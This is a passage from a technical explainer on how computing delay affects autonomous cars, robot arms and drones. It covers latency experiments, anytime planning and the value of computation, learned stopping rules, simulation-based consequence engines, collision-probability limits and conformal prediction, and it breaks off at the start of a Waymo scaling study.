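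Liu and colleagues also increased the delay in a simulated car's commands until it crashed. A car travelling at 20 km/h, 10 metres behind a braking vehicle, could avoid a crash with a delay of up to 622 milliseconds. At 35 km/h the limit was 411 milliseconds. When a vehicle emerged from behind an obstruction 3.9 metres ahead of a car at 25 km/h, the limit was 160 milliseconds.

The researchers then modified two driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source Autoware. When time ran short, the modified software predicted the movements of objects within 20 metres first and left the rest for later. It also did some calculations in advance and used idle processors. These changes, which didn't require a faster computer, cut Apollo's average latency from 74 to 52 milliseconds and its worst latency from 203 to 124. Autoware's worst latency fell from 210 to 159 milliseconds.

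In 329 simulated emergencies, the changes prevented about 93% of Apollo's crashes and 61% of Autoware's. One reason for the difference may be that Apollo's new worst-case delay is well below the 160-millisecond limit, while Autoware's is right at it. Liu and colleagues selected these emergencies because they required fast reactions, so the 93% is weak evidence of the share of ordinary crashes that lower latency would prevent. In 8,000 scenarios with normal traffic, the changes caused no additional crashes, but they made the car more cautious, and Apollo's journeys took about 6% longer.

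### Newer driving systems with added delay

Both studies used software and processors that are now several years old. More recent experiments add a known delay to newer driving networks and measure how performance changes. In the simulations of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving*, cars with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay collided on 0 to 25% of routes, depending on the network. Collisions rose sharply at 150 milliseconds, and at 200 milliseconds the cars collided on 83 to 100% of routes.

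*SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline over 660 simulated drives at each delay. Its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other violations, was 76 out of 100 with a delay of 100 milliseconds, 50 with 500 milliseconds and 11 with one second. At one second, the car successfully completed fewer than 1% of its routes. The delay made the car act on old information, but it also made the car decide less often, which caused part of the decline. The simulated car made each decision only after the previous one took effect, so a one-second delay limited it to one decision a second.

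Both experiments find that the first 100 milliseconds of delay matter much less than delays beyond that, but they do not suggest a common safe limit. A network that fails completely at 200 milliseconds in one simulator may have learned to make constant small steering corrections, which become unstable when they arrive late, whereas another network may follow a smoother path.

Measurements on physical vehicles are harder to compare. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports a total latency of 277 milliseconds for a student team's driverless racing car and gives typical human reaction times while driving as 600 to 700 milliseconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 11 metres in the time between the two responses. But the racing car follows a track marked by cones, which are much easier to interpret than a street, and a fast response helps only if the software has correctly identified what it is responding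 to.

### Robot arms and moving targets

Vision-language-action models are slower than conventional robot controllers, but most benchmarks don't show the consequences because nothing in the scene moves while the robot computes. *VLALAGBENCH* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses moving targets. A simulated arm had to drop a package into a moving basket, set a bowl on a moving plate, pick up a bowl from a moving cabinet, or open a drawer in a moving cabinet.

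They tested three publicly available models, π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, with delays from 0 to 250 milliseconds and 200 attempts in each setting. These delays are realistic because π0.5 takes about 73 milliseconds on a current onboard robot computer, and a distant data centre can add 200 milliseconds of network delay.

When the plate moved at 0.1 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay reduced π0.5's success rate at setting down the bowl from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up a bowl moving at the same speed fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the targets were almost stationary, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points.

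Wen and colleagues trace the losses to two effects. First, the robot acts on an old image. The plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, and the bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre. The same error matters less for the basket, whose opening is 12 centimetres wide. Second, the arm stands still while the model computes. At a delay of 200 milliseconds, these pauses reduced the arm's average approach speed to the basket by 34%. A robot can avoid them by computing its next movements while still carrying out the current ones.

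The researchers repeated some tests on a small physical arm running MolmoAct2. When they raised the delay from 267 to 467 milliseconds, successful pickups of a small bag moving at 0.02 m/s fell from three out of five to none. If the delay made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in six, so this result only weakly supports the simulations.

Task success also doesn't measure injury risk. A bowl that misses the plate counts as a failure although it hurts nobody, and the tests included no people for the arm to hit. An arm that stops to compute misses more moving targets, but it is less likely to injure someone while it is still. The position error from using old images does matter for safety, and it grows with the speed of whatever is moving. In 100 milliseconds, a plate moving at 0.1 m/s travels 1 centimetre, while a person walking at 1.6 m/s travels 16 centimetres.

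### A general-purpose model at the wheel

The delays are far longer when a general-purpose AI model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, drives a car directly. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler (2026) connected four such models to a 2022 Toyota Corolla in a parking lot. The models received camera images and set the steering and a speed between 0.5 and 3.5 m/s. Each command lasted from 5 to 60 seconds, and the car kept moving while the model computed the next one. If no new command arrived in time, the car braked. A human driver kept a foot over the brake pedal.

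The course was 127 metres long, with cones along both sides, and each model had up to three attempts. GPT-6 Astra finished on its second attempt, reaching the parking area after 4 minutes and 44 seconds, where a person would need well under a minute. Claude Fable 5.1 got 45% of the way on its third attempt, while Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol never got past the first corner. The human driver had to brake in all ten failed attempts.

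The median time between a model's previous action and its next driving command was 4.9 seconds for Astra, 5.4 for Sol, 12.5 for Grok and 22.2 for Fable. Astra's car typically moved about 4 metres between capturing the latest image and starting the command based on it. At a city speed of 50 km/h, a car would travel 68 metres in 4.9 seconds.

Stopping the car during computation avoids this problem on an empty course but creates others. Fable often let its command expire and waited at a standstill. When the Corolla was stopped, its steering motor took about 4 seconds to complete most of a turn of the wheel, compared with 1.9 seconds when the car was rolling, so the car began its turns late.

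Faster computing alone would not have fixed most of the failures. Eight of the 11 attempts ended at the first corner, where the models misjudged which side of a line of cones to drive on, and a model that made the same mistake in a tenth of a second would still have left the course.

The trial is too small to rank the models reliably. Each model had one conversation and remembered its earlier attempts, so its three attempts were not independent tests. Even a model that finishes in only 5% of such conversations could have finished in this one by chance. The models also ran in different companies' software, which affected their response times, and the car's turning circle was too wide for some late corrections. The progress scores depend on how far the car was allowed to be from the centre line. Ramabadran and colleagues set the limit at 4 metres, which gave Astra's first attempt a score of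 49%, but a limit of 3 metres would have given it 17%. The course had no traffic or pedestrians, so the results cannot give a collision rate for ordinary driving.

### Where faster computing stops helping

At 30 m/s, the car in the first example needs 64 metres to brake even if its computer responds instantly. If the sensors and brakes add a total of 0.25 seconds of delay, and doubling the computing power halves the computing time, the stopping distance falls as follows.

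| Computing power | Computing time | Stopping distance | Saved by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 400 ms | 83.8 m | |
| 2 units | 200 ms | 77.8 m | 6 m |
| 4 units | 100 ms | 74.8 m | 3 m |
| 8 units | 50 ms | 73.3 m | 1.5 m |
| Unlimited | 0 ms | 71.8 m | |

Each doubling of computing power saves half as many metres as the one before and requires twice as much additional computing power, so the additional computing power needed per metre saved quadruples. Past a certain point, better tyres, quicker brakes or a lower speed will be a more efficient way to reduce the stopping distance.

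The fixed delays can be longer than the computing time. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports a total delay of 500 milliseconds in a car that a person drives remotely over a network, with nearly 400 coming from the camera and the vehicle's steering and pedal mechanisms. The researchers could not measure the mechanical delay directly, so they estimated it by subtracting the other parts from the total. If the estimate is right, eliminating all the computing and network delay would still leave about four-fifths of the total.

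Drones face a similar limit, although they can often avoid an obstacle by moving sideways instead of stopping. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza derived the highest speed at which a drone can still do this in *How Fast Is Too Fast?* (2019). In a simplified version of their argument, the drone detects an obstacle at distance s, responds after a latency τ, and then has to move sideways by a distance r with acceleration a. The sideways movement takes √(2r/a) seconds, so the maximum speed is

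v(max) = s ÷ (τ + √(2r/a)).

With a sensing range of 10 metres, a latency of 100 milliseconds and a sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², a drone can fly at up to 24 m/s and still move the half metre needed to avoid an obstacle. Halving the latency raises this limit to 27 m/s, an increase of 14%. For a drone that accelerates four times as hard, halving the latency raises the limit by 24%, because the sideways movement takes up less of the available time. Faster computing therefore helps more on a machine that can respond quickly to its commands.

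This calculation treats the drone as a point that can accelerate instantly in any direction. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can move sideways, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) adds the tilting time to the formula. If tilting takes 100 milliseconds, the first drone's limit drops to 19 m/s, and halving the latency raises that limit by only 11%. *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) extends the analysis to moving obstacles, for which the relevant speed is how fast the drone and obstacle approach each other. It also includes the time the software needs to track an object and decide to react.

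The maximum speed rises in direct proportion to the sensing range. For the drone that has to tilt, a sensor that detects obstacles 20% farther away would raise its maximum speed by 20%, almost twice as much as halving the latency would.

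## Deciding how long to compute before acting

Even with a fast computer, a vehicle or robot needs a rule for when to stop computing and act. A planner that stops after 50 milliseconds may pick a poor manoeuvre, while one that runs for half a second may pick a good one too late. Designers usually fix the planning time in advance, as Budd, Lacerda and Hawes note in *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (2026). But a fixed time that suits a crowded car park may be too long when a cyclist swerves.

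### Anytime algorithms and performance profiles

An anytime algorithm has an answer ready whenever the system interrupts it, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs. A path planner, for example, might first find a long route around a parked van and then shorten it. *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) describes a simulated robot whose anytime planner took about 30% as long as a standard search to find paths about 10% longer than the shortest one.

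A performance profile plots an algorithm's expected answer quality against computing time. Developers can measure it by running the algorithm on many sample problems. The curve also depends on input quality, because a planner with a poor map produces worse plans however long it runs.

Profiles help a developer divide time between modules. Suppose the quality of each module's output rises as 1 − e^(−λt), where λ sets how quickly the module improves, and the overall quality is the sum of the two. With a total time T, the first module should get

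t₁ = (ln λ₁ − ln λ₂ + λ₂T) ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂).

If perception improves at a rate of 0.04 per millisecond, planning improves at 0.02, and they share 100 milliseconds, perception should get about 45 milliseconds and planning about 55. At that split, an extra millisecond would improve either module by the same amount. Perception gets less time, although it improves faster at first, because its gains shrink faster.

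Some algorithms, which Zilberstein calls contract algorithms, need to know their time limit in advance and may produce nothing useful if stopped early. A developer can make one interruptible by running it repeatedly, doubling the limit each time (for example, 10, 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds), and keeping the last finished answer. In the worst case, the interruptible version takes four times as long to reach a given quality, though in one fault-diagnosis system it took only about twice as long. Zilberstein lists motorway driving among the tasks that need interruptible algorithms, because nobody can predict when the scene will change.

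### The value of computation

The value of computation is the expected improvement in the outcome from computing longer, minus the cost of the delay and resources. The rule that follows from it is to continue while this value is positive. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, traces the idea to work by Eric Horvitz and by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald that began in the late 1980s. In its simplest form,

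value of computation = V(t + Δt) − V(t) − C(Δt).

Here V(t) is the expected value of the plan available at time t, and C(Δt) is the cost of waiting for a further Δt.

Suppose a van pulls out ahead of a car. The car's first plan has a 10% chance of a crash, and every 50 milliseconds of further planning halves that chance. But the gap to the van shrinks while the car computes, which adds a risk that grows with the square of the computing time. The figures in the table are illustrative, and adding the two risks slightly overstates the total.

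| Computing time | Risk from a poor plan | Risk from acting late | Total crash risk | Gain from the last 50 ms | Cost of the last 50 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 10.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% | | |
| 50 ms | 5.0% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 ms | 2.5% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 2.5 points | 0.6 points |
| 150 ms | 1.3% | 1.8% | 3.1% | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 200 ms | 0.6% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 0.6 points | 1.4 points |
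| 250 ms | 0.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |

The car should stop planning after 150 milliseconds, because planning for another 50 would add more risk than it removes. Planning for 250 milliseconds would produce the best plan in the table, but would make a crash slightly more likely than planning for only 50 milliseconds.

A computer twice as fast would halve the planning risk every 25 milliseconds. The best computing time in the table would then be 100 milliseconds, with a total risk of about 1.4%. The car would act sooner and still do a third more computing, since the new computer does as much in 100 milliseconds as the old one does in 200.

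### Why looking one step ahead can stop too early

In the table, the car finds the best time to stop computing by looking only at the next 50 milliseconds. Zilberstein proves that this works, for small enough steps, if each step improves the plan less than the one before and its delay does more harm, because once a step is not worth taking, every later one is worth even less.

Real planners often improve in jumps. Suppose the car's planner spends its first 100 milliseconds refining a swerve that still has a 10% chance of a crash, then at 150 milliseconds finds a braking manoeuvre with a 1% chance. Waiting for the braking manoeuvre gives a total risk of 2.8%, including the risk from acting late. But the one-step rule stops at once and accepts the 10% risk, because the first 50 milliseconds of computing don't make the swerve any safer and the delay adds 0.2 percentage points of risk.

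*Learning When to Quit* (Sung, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2021) shows how such a jump arises. A robot has to get past a wall with a narrow gap in the middle and a wide gap at the top. The planner tries random movements, so it tends to find the long route through the wide gap first and the short route through the narrow gap later. The jump comes when the planner finds the short route, which happens at a different time in each run and in some runs not at all.

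The harm from delay can cause the same mistake. When a car has barely enough room to brake, the first few milliseconds of delay add the most to its impact speed. A one-step rule might stop computing at that point, just before the planner would have found a way to steer around the obstacle.

When Lin tried predicting the effect of several planning steps instead of one, the prediction errors accumulated and performance was poor.

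### Planning while the world moves

Lin treats planning as an action that carries a penalty and affects where the machine ends up. At each step, the software compares the expected penalty of acting on the current plan with that of planning once more, including the effect of any drift while it plans. Finding the exact best choice can take longer than solving the original problem, so Lin estimates it from how much the last planning step improved the plan, assuming that the machine will plan only once more.

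Lin tested this on simulated grids of 100 by 100 squares, where winds helped or hindered a moving agent. In one grid, the agent stayed still while it planned. Its starting plan was about ten times worse than the best possible one, so more planning could improve it a lot, and Lin's method did better than even the best-tuned fixed schedule.

In another grid, the wind carried the agent while it planned, almost always away from the goal. Planning for one to three steps at the start and then moving was nearly the best approach. Lin's method did well in many runs, but it occasionally planned for too long, and the agent drifted into unfamiliar squares where the method had no record of how fast its plan was improving. It had to plan again to get one, and the agent drifted further. In a third grid, a helpful wind along the top edge gave the agent a way back, and the method did much better.

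A car closing on an obstacle is more like the agent in the second grid, because it can't undo the distance it covers while planning. A fixed limit on planning time would probably have prevented the worst of Lin's runs, and a vehicle can combine such a limit with a value-of-computation rule.

### Learning when to stop

Instead of predicting the next step from the last one, a developer can train software on records of past planning runs. Sung and colleagues let their planners run to the end, worked out with hindsight when each should have stopped, and trained neural networks to reproduce those decisions. They scored each decision as

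U = wq − (1 − w)t,

where q is the quality of the path from 0 to 1, t is the fraction of the allowed time used, and w is the weight on quality.

With w = 0.8 and the common planner RRT*, the best network scored 0.670. Stopping at a fixed time scored 0.575, and choosing the stopping time with perfect hindsight scored 0.677, so the network closed about 93% of the gap. With w = 0.2, which penalizes time more heavily, the same type of network scored 0.074, barely above the 0.072 for a fixed time. Another method from the same paper, which learned an explicit model of the planner's progress, scored only 0.031.

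This suggests that learned stopping helps least in emergencies, when time matters most. However, the experiments measured quality by path length on a flat simulated map and started timing only after the planner had found a first collision-free path, so they did not test emergencies.

A planner also may not know how good its current plan is. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, trained a network to decide when to stop planning, using information that takes little computation to obtain, such as how much searching the planner has done and how often actions fail in the current problem. In nearly all their test problems, the planner needed more than one step to produce any plan of its own, so a rule that stops when one more step is not expected to improve the plan would have stopped after the first step.

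Software that carefully evaluated the plan at every step did worse overall than the network, because the evaluations increased the computation for each planning step by about 50% to 100% and the software learned to stop very early. Deciding whether to compute also takes computation, and it has to take much less than the planning it controls.

The 2026 study by Budd and colleagues extends this to machines that alternate between planning and moving, so the network also learns where to plan. In one simulation, a robot crosses a radioactive area and absorbs radiation both while planning and while moving. In the run they describe, it planned briefly at the start, moved to a spot with little radiation, planned for longer there, and then planned only once more on an 80-step journey.

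A method's excess cost is its cost above that of a perfect plan made with no planning cost. In the radioactive world, Lin's one-step method had 2.4 times as much excess cost as the trained network. Most of the network's gain there came from anticipating places where planning would cost less, which a one-step method can't do. In a racing world where an obstacle might block the nearer finish line, Lin's method had 37% more excess cost than the network, and the best fixed ratio of planning to moving had 51% more.

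A delivery robot could apply the same idea by doing its long planning on the pavement before it starts to cross a road. But a robot on a real street would not fully have either of the advantages present in the tests, where the network had trained on 10,000 problems of the same kind as the test problems and the planner had an accurate model of each world.

### Deadlines that change with the scene

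A driving system can set a deadline for each cycle and use the most accurate software that can meet it. This is simpler than calculating the value of computation at every moment, which most driving software does not do. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) argues that the deadline should change with the scene. In its example, a fast object detector can detect a pedestrian 40 metres away, while a more accurate one can do so at 72 metres but takes about half a second longer.

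In this example, a car travelling at 7 m/s needs 7.7 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 metres with the slower, more accurate one. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, only the fast detector prevents a collision. At 17 m/s, the car needs 43 metres to stop with the fast detector, which first detects the pedestrian at 40 metres. With the accurate detector, the car needs about 52 metres but detects the pedestrian at 72 metres, so it can stop in time.

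In one self-driving system, a central policy uses factors such as the distance to obstacles to set a deadline for the whole cycle, then divides that time among the modules. Each module selects a version of its algorithm that should finish in time. If a module still runs late, it outputs a partial result or an updated version of its last one, and later modules adjust to the time that remains. After repeated missed deadlines, the car can brake or pull over.

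Designers of safety-critical machines usually reserve enough time for the slowest case. Gog and colleagues found that the 99th-percentile latency of perception in Baidu's Apollo was 3.3 times the average. A schedule that allows for such delays would leave the processors idle for part of most cycles, when they could be running more accurate networks.

Over 50 km of difficult simulated driving, the changing deadlines led to 68% fewer collisions than running the same modules the way standard robot software does, with no enforced deadlines. The 68% therefore includes the benefit of having deadlines as well as the benefit of changing them. The scenarios were chosen to be challenging, so the result does not predict the reduction in ordinary traffic. Evaluators reproduced the results on a machine the developers provided, according to sysartifacts' *D3*, a record of checks on the published software.

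A deadline can also allow a small chance of failure. Sifat, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *A Safety-Performance Metric Enabling Computational Awareness in Autonomous Robots*, require

P(R > τ) ≤ λ,

where R is the response time of a safety-critical task, τ is the longest safe response and λ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Their score penalizes every violation and gives credit for extra computation only when there are none. Because a car runs many cycles a second, even a small λ can allow frequent late responses.

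### Keeping slow reasoning out of the control loop

A vision-language model can take seconds to interpret a scene, so it may miss even a generous deadline. Many robots that use such models stop and wait for the answer. *TIC-VLA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs the model alongside a fast controller that never waits for it. The model identifies important objects, predicts what they will do and suggests where to go. At every control step, the controller combines the latest camera image with the model's most recent finished output.

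That output is based on earlier images, so the controller also receives its age and how far the robot has moved and turned since those images were taken. If the model placed a doorway 5 metres ahead and the robot has since moved 2 metres towards it, the controller can calculate that the doorway is now 3 metres away. This corrects only for the robot's own movement. If a person has since stepped into the doorway, the controller has to detect them from the current image.

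Huang and colleagues trained the controller with random delays of 0 to 10 seconds, because a controller trained only on fresh information can fail badly when the information is old. They report that their system navigated better than earlier vision-language-action models, in simulation and on a physical robot, even when the reasoning took several seconds. Although the training penalized collisions with people, better navigation does not establish a lower injury rate.

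A developer can also shorten the wait, much of which comes from writing out the reasoning word by word. If a model takes 20 milliseconds per token, a 40-token explanation takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 8 metres. A model can instead learn from written reasoning during training but output only the action when it drives, or output the action first and the explanation afterwards. Either way, the car doesn't wait for the text, but the action can't draw on written reasoning, which may or may not have improved it.

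Another option is speculative decoding, which produces the same text faster. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once and keeps those it accepts. If each round takes 25 milliseconds and yields four tokens on average, the 40-token explanation takes a quarter of a second. The large model accepts the most drafted tokens when the reasoning is routine, such as "the road ahead is clear, keep going". In a strange scene, it might accept so few that each round yields only 1.25 tokens, and the explanation takes 0.8 seconds again. Speculative decoding can therefore reduce average latency a lot while leaving the slowest, most unusual cases as slow as before.

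### Spending more on the dangerous moments

Since most moments of driving involve no hazard, a developer might save heavy computation for the few that do. If a trigger selects a fraction f of moments and the car uses k times the normal computation in them, then

average computation = 1 + f(k − 1).

Using 100 times the computation in 0.1% of moments raises the average by only 9.9%.

The safety gain depends on how well the trigger works. If it catches a share r of the total risk, and the extra computation removes a share e of the risk it catches, then

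residual risk = 1 − re,

as a fraction of the original risk.

| Share of risk caught (r) | Share of that removed (e) | Residual risk | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 1.8-fold |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 5.3-fold |
| 90% | 100% | 10% | 10-fold |
| 99% | 90% | 10.9% | 9.2-fold |
| 99% | 99% | 2% | 50-fold |

If the trigger misses 10% of the risk, extra computation can reduce the total risk at most tenfold. To reduce it further, the developer has to improve the trigger, usually by making it more sensitive, which also produces more false alarms. If catching 99% of the risk meant selecting 1% of moments for extra computation instead of 0.1%, average computation would roughly double.

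The average also doesn't show how long the extra computation takes. A calculation that normally takes 10 milliseconds would take a second with 100 times the work, unless most of the car's processors usually sit idle. That delay is acceptable when the hazard is roadworks 200 metres ahead, or when a robot arm can pause safely, but it is too long when a child runs out from between parked cars. A bigger computer could finish sooner, but the owner pays for the hardware whether or not it is busy. In the earlier cost example, electricity made up less than a fifth of the computer's cost per mile, so using the computer only in dangerous moments would save less than that.

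The trigger may also fail in the same situations as the software it is meant to help. If the normal perception software misses a pedestrian, a trigger that relies on its output will not start the extra computation. A trigger that uses other information, such as a radar reading or a map that marks schools and junctions, still can.

Developers can measure r only on hazards they know about. By the rule of three, they need about 300 independent examples with no misses to show with 95% confidence that a trigger misses fewer than 1% of dangerous moments. This test counts every moment equally, but r depends on how much risk each moment carries, so a trigger that passes could still miss a large share of the risk if its few misses are the deadliest cases.

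## Predicting and simulating outcomes on board

A vehicle or robot that has time to compute before acting can use that time to simulate its options. The software proposes several actions, simulates the outcome of each, scores the outcomes and starts the action with the best score. It repeats this with new sensor data, usually before the machine has finished the action, so a later cycle can correct an earlier prediction.

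*Robots with Internal Models* (Winfield, 2014) gives the example of a robot with a wall on its left and a deep hole straight ahead. In simulation, moving left ends in a collision and moving straight ahead ends in the hole, while moving right and standing still are safe. The simulator passes the two safe actions to the robot's normal controller, which moves the robot right because its destination is that way.

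If every action is dangerous, the software needs a scale of danger to find the least bad one. Winfield suggests scoring outcomes from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), for people as well as for the robot. In another of his examples, a person is about to walk into the hole. If the robot blocks the way, they collide at low speed, which scores 4 for both. If it does anything else, the person falls in and scores 10. A robot that puts the person's score first would deliberately bump into the person. A designer has to decide how bad the collision and the fall are, because the simulator only predicts them.

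### A consequence engine in a corridor

Winfield calls this kind of simulator a consequence engine. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) built one for a small wheeled robot that had to travel the length of a 2.2-by-1-metre corridor. Five other robots wandered around the corridor, standing in for people looking at their phones.

The engine's object tracker supplies the position of every robot. An internal simulator, which contains a model of the corridor and copies of the robots' control software, predicts where all the robots would go if its own robot took a given action. An action evaluator labels the action dangerous if another robot would come within 22 centimetres of it at any point. The safety logic scores the action by how well it moves the robot towards its goal, then subtracts a penalty if the action is dangerous. The penalty is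 typically 100 times the highest possible score, so a dangerous action can be chosen only when there are no safe ones. The action selector chooses the action with the highest score.

The engine repeated this loop about twice a second on a laptop. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half-second cycle. The robots moved at no more than 0.1 m/s and needed about 10 seconds of warning to avoid each other, so the engine had time to simulate about 30 candidate actions per cycle. To save computation, it ignored robots and destinations outside an area around the robot, and it ran about nine simulations per cycle.

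Looking further ahead would not necessarily have made the robot safer, because prediction errors grow with time. Over a long enough period, almost any action also leads to a close encounter, so the robot would never move. Blum and colleagues let the engine vary its look-ahead between 7.5 and 15 seconds. The engine lengthened the look-ahead after a safe result, and shortened it and reran the simulation after a dangerous one.

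The engine was compared with a reactive controller, which drove straight towards the goal and swerved only when infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. The table gives averages over 54 pairs of runs with physical robots.

| Measure | Reactive controller | Consequence engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Travel time | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |
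| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |

With the engine, the robot spent roughly 0.6 seconds of each run close to another robot, compared with about 5 seconds with the reactive controller, but its journey took 61% longer. Blum and colleagues do not report the number of collisions, and the reactive robot generally avoided contact too. The experiment therefore measures how well the robot kept its distance, not how many injuries the engine might prevent.

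Some of the improvement may also have come from better sensing. The engine received every robot's position from a motion-capture system above the corridor, while the reactive controller could not detect a robot 22 centimetres away.

The researchers also ran 88 pairs of runs entirely in simulation, where the engine's internal model matched the simulated world exactly. In these runs, the share of time spent close to another robot was only 0.35%, about a sixth of the figure for the physical robots. Even the physical robots were unusually easy to predict, because the engine had a copy of their control software, and no such copy exists for a pedestrian.

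Another difficulty would arise if two robots using this engine met. Each would predict that the other would not plan around it, so they might keep stepping aside in the same direction, as two people sometimes do on a pavement. Blum and colleagues expect that small random differences in movement would usually end the standoff.

### How the cost of rollouts grows

The basic cost of simulating outcomes is

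cost = actions × futures × time steps.

If a car considers 20 manoeuvres and 10 possible paths for a pedestrian, and simulates each combination for five seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, it computes 20 × 10 × 50, or 10,000 steps. If it replans ten times a second, it has to compute 100,000 steps a second.

This assumes the car sticks to one manoeuvre for each rollout. If it could switch to any of the 20 manoeuvres every second, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences, and a single plan would take 1.6 billion steps. Blum and colleagues avoided this growth by simulating one action at a time and relying on the next cycle to change it. But such a planner may reject a safe option. If a car could safely creep forward for two seconds and then stop, a simulator that keeps it creeping for five might predict a collision.

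Additional road users also multiply the cost. Five pedestrians with 10 possible paths each have 100,000 combinations of paths, so a planner usually simulates a random sample. If the true collision probability is p, the typical error of an estimate from N independent rollouts is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

If the true probability is 1%, an estimate from 100 rollouts is typically off by 1 percentage point, and an estimate from 10,000 by 0.1 points. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. The error does not depend on the number of pedestrians, but each rollout takes longer with more of them.

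A simulation's level of detail matters at least as much. Winfield mentions a detailed simulation of a humanoid robot that took 40 seconds on a workstation to simulate 10 seconds. The simple simulator in the corridor experiment needed about 17 milliseconds for the same 10 seconds. Both computers are now old, but a designer still must choose between a few detailed rollouts and many rough ones.

### Limits on collision probability

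The consequence engine in the corridor simulated only one future for each action, so it could simply reject any action that looked dangerous. If the software simulates hundreds of futures, nearly every useful action will lead to a collision in some of them. A planner can instead set a limit δ on the collision probability:

minimize expected cost, subject to P(collision) ≤ δ.

The quantity the planner minimises includes travel time and discomfort. Suppose overtaking a cyclist now would save six seconds but has a 0.4% chance of a collision, while waiting has a 0.01% chance. If the limit on collision probability is 0.1%, the car waits. If no action meets the limit, the car needs a separate rule, such as choosing the action with the lowest collision probability or starting a fallback manoeuvre.

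Some planners calculate a collision probability for each time step instead of counting collisions in rollouts. The probability for the whole manoeuvre cannot exceed the sum over its steps, so a planner could share a limit of 0.1% among 50 steps by allowing 0.002% in each. This keeps the total within the limit but is often too cautious, because a single path that overlaps with a pedestrian for five steps counts five times.

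A limit on collision risk that seems strict for a single decision can allow frequent crashes over many miles. If a car makes ten risky decisions a mile and each has a 0.1% chance of a collision, it will crash about once every 100 miles. Crashes in the United States damage about one vehicle for every 143,000 miles of driving. To match that rate, the car would need a limit of about 1 in 1.4 million per decision.

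Rollouts can't easily show that an action meets such a limit. If 1,000 independent rollouts of a decision produce no collisions, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.3% on its collision probability, even if the simulator is perfect. Showing that the probability is below 1 in 1.4 million would take about 4.3 million rollouts without a collision. A developer can reduce this number by simulating dangerous futures more often than they occur and giving each one less weight, but the weights are correct only if the developer knows how often those futures occur.

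An imperfect simulator weakens the limit further. Suppose that 2% of pedestrians in this situation turn back suddenly, and the simulator never includes this. Even if the simulator is otherwise accurate, 1,000 rollouts without a collision support a limit of about 2.3%, which is 0.3% from the limited number of rollouts plus the missing 2%. A million rollouts would reduce the 0.3% to almost nothing but leave the 2% unchanged. Rollouts are more reliable for comparing actions, because some of the simulator's errors affect all the actions alike.

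### Conformal prediction

A developer can also measure how wrong a prediction model usually is and keep the car out of a region of that size. Conformal prediction is a way of choosing the size. The developer takes n pedestrians whom the model did not see in training, predicts where each will be one second later, and measures the distance from the prediction to the person's actual position. To leave a chance of at most α that a new pedestrian ends up outside the region, the developer sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

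k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 pedestrians and α = 5%, k is 950. If the 950th smallest error is 0.8 metres, the car draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 metres around each predicted position. The coverage statement is

P(the new pedestrian is inside the circle) ≥ 1 − α.

The statement holds because the new pedestrian's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being one of the 950 smallest. This is true even if the prediction model is a neural network that nobody fully understands. But the new pedestrian must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning the order in which the pedestrians appeared carries no information about their errors. A new city or a change in the weather can break this assumption.

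The 95% is also an average over pedestrians. If one pedestrian in ten is a child, the circle could contain 99% of the adults and only 60% of the children and still reach 95% overall. A developer can calculate separate circles for adults and children, but only if the car can tell them apart and there are enough examples of each.

If the car's whole body stays outside the circle, the chance of hitting that pedestrian at that moment is at most 5%, which is far too high for a final safety limit. Reducing α to 0.1% with the same 999 pedestrians gives k = 999, so the radius becomes the largest error in the data. A limit of 1 in 1.4 million would require data on at least 1.4 million pedestrians. To cover a whole path instead of one moment, the developer can rank each pedestrian's largest error along the path, which usually makes the region bigger.

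The car only has to look up the stored radius, so this method takes almost no onboard computation. More computation helps by improving the prediction model. If a larger model halves all the errors, the circle's radius shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4 metres with the same coverage, and the car can pass pedestrians more closely or brake for fewer of them.

### Waymo's scaling study

To study how much a larger model improves predictions, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Each model uses the last five seconds of traffic to jointly predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The models have between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.

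The training loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what road users actually did, fell with the training computation C according to

L(C) = aC^b + L∞.

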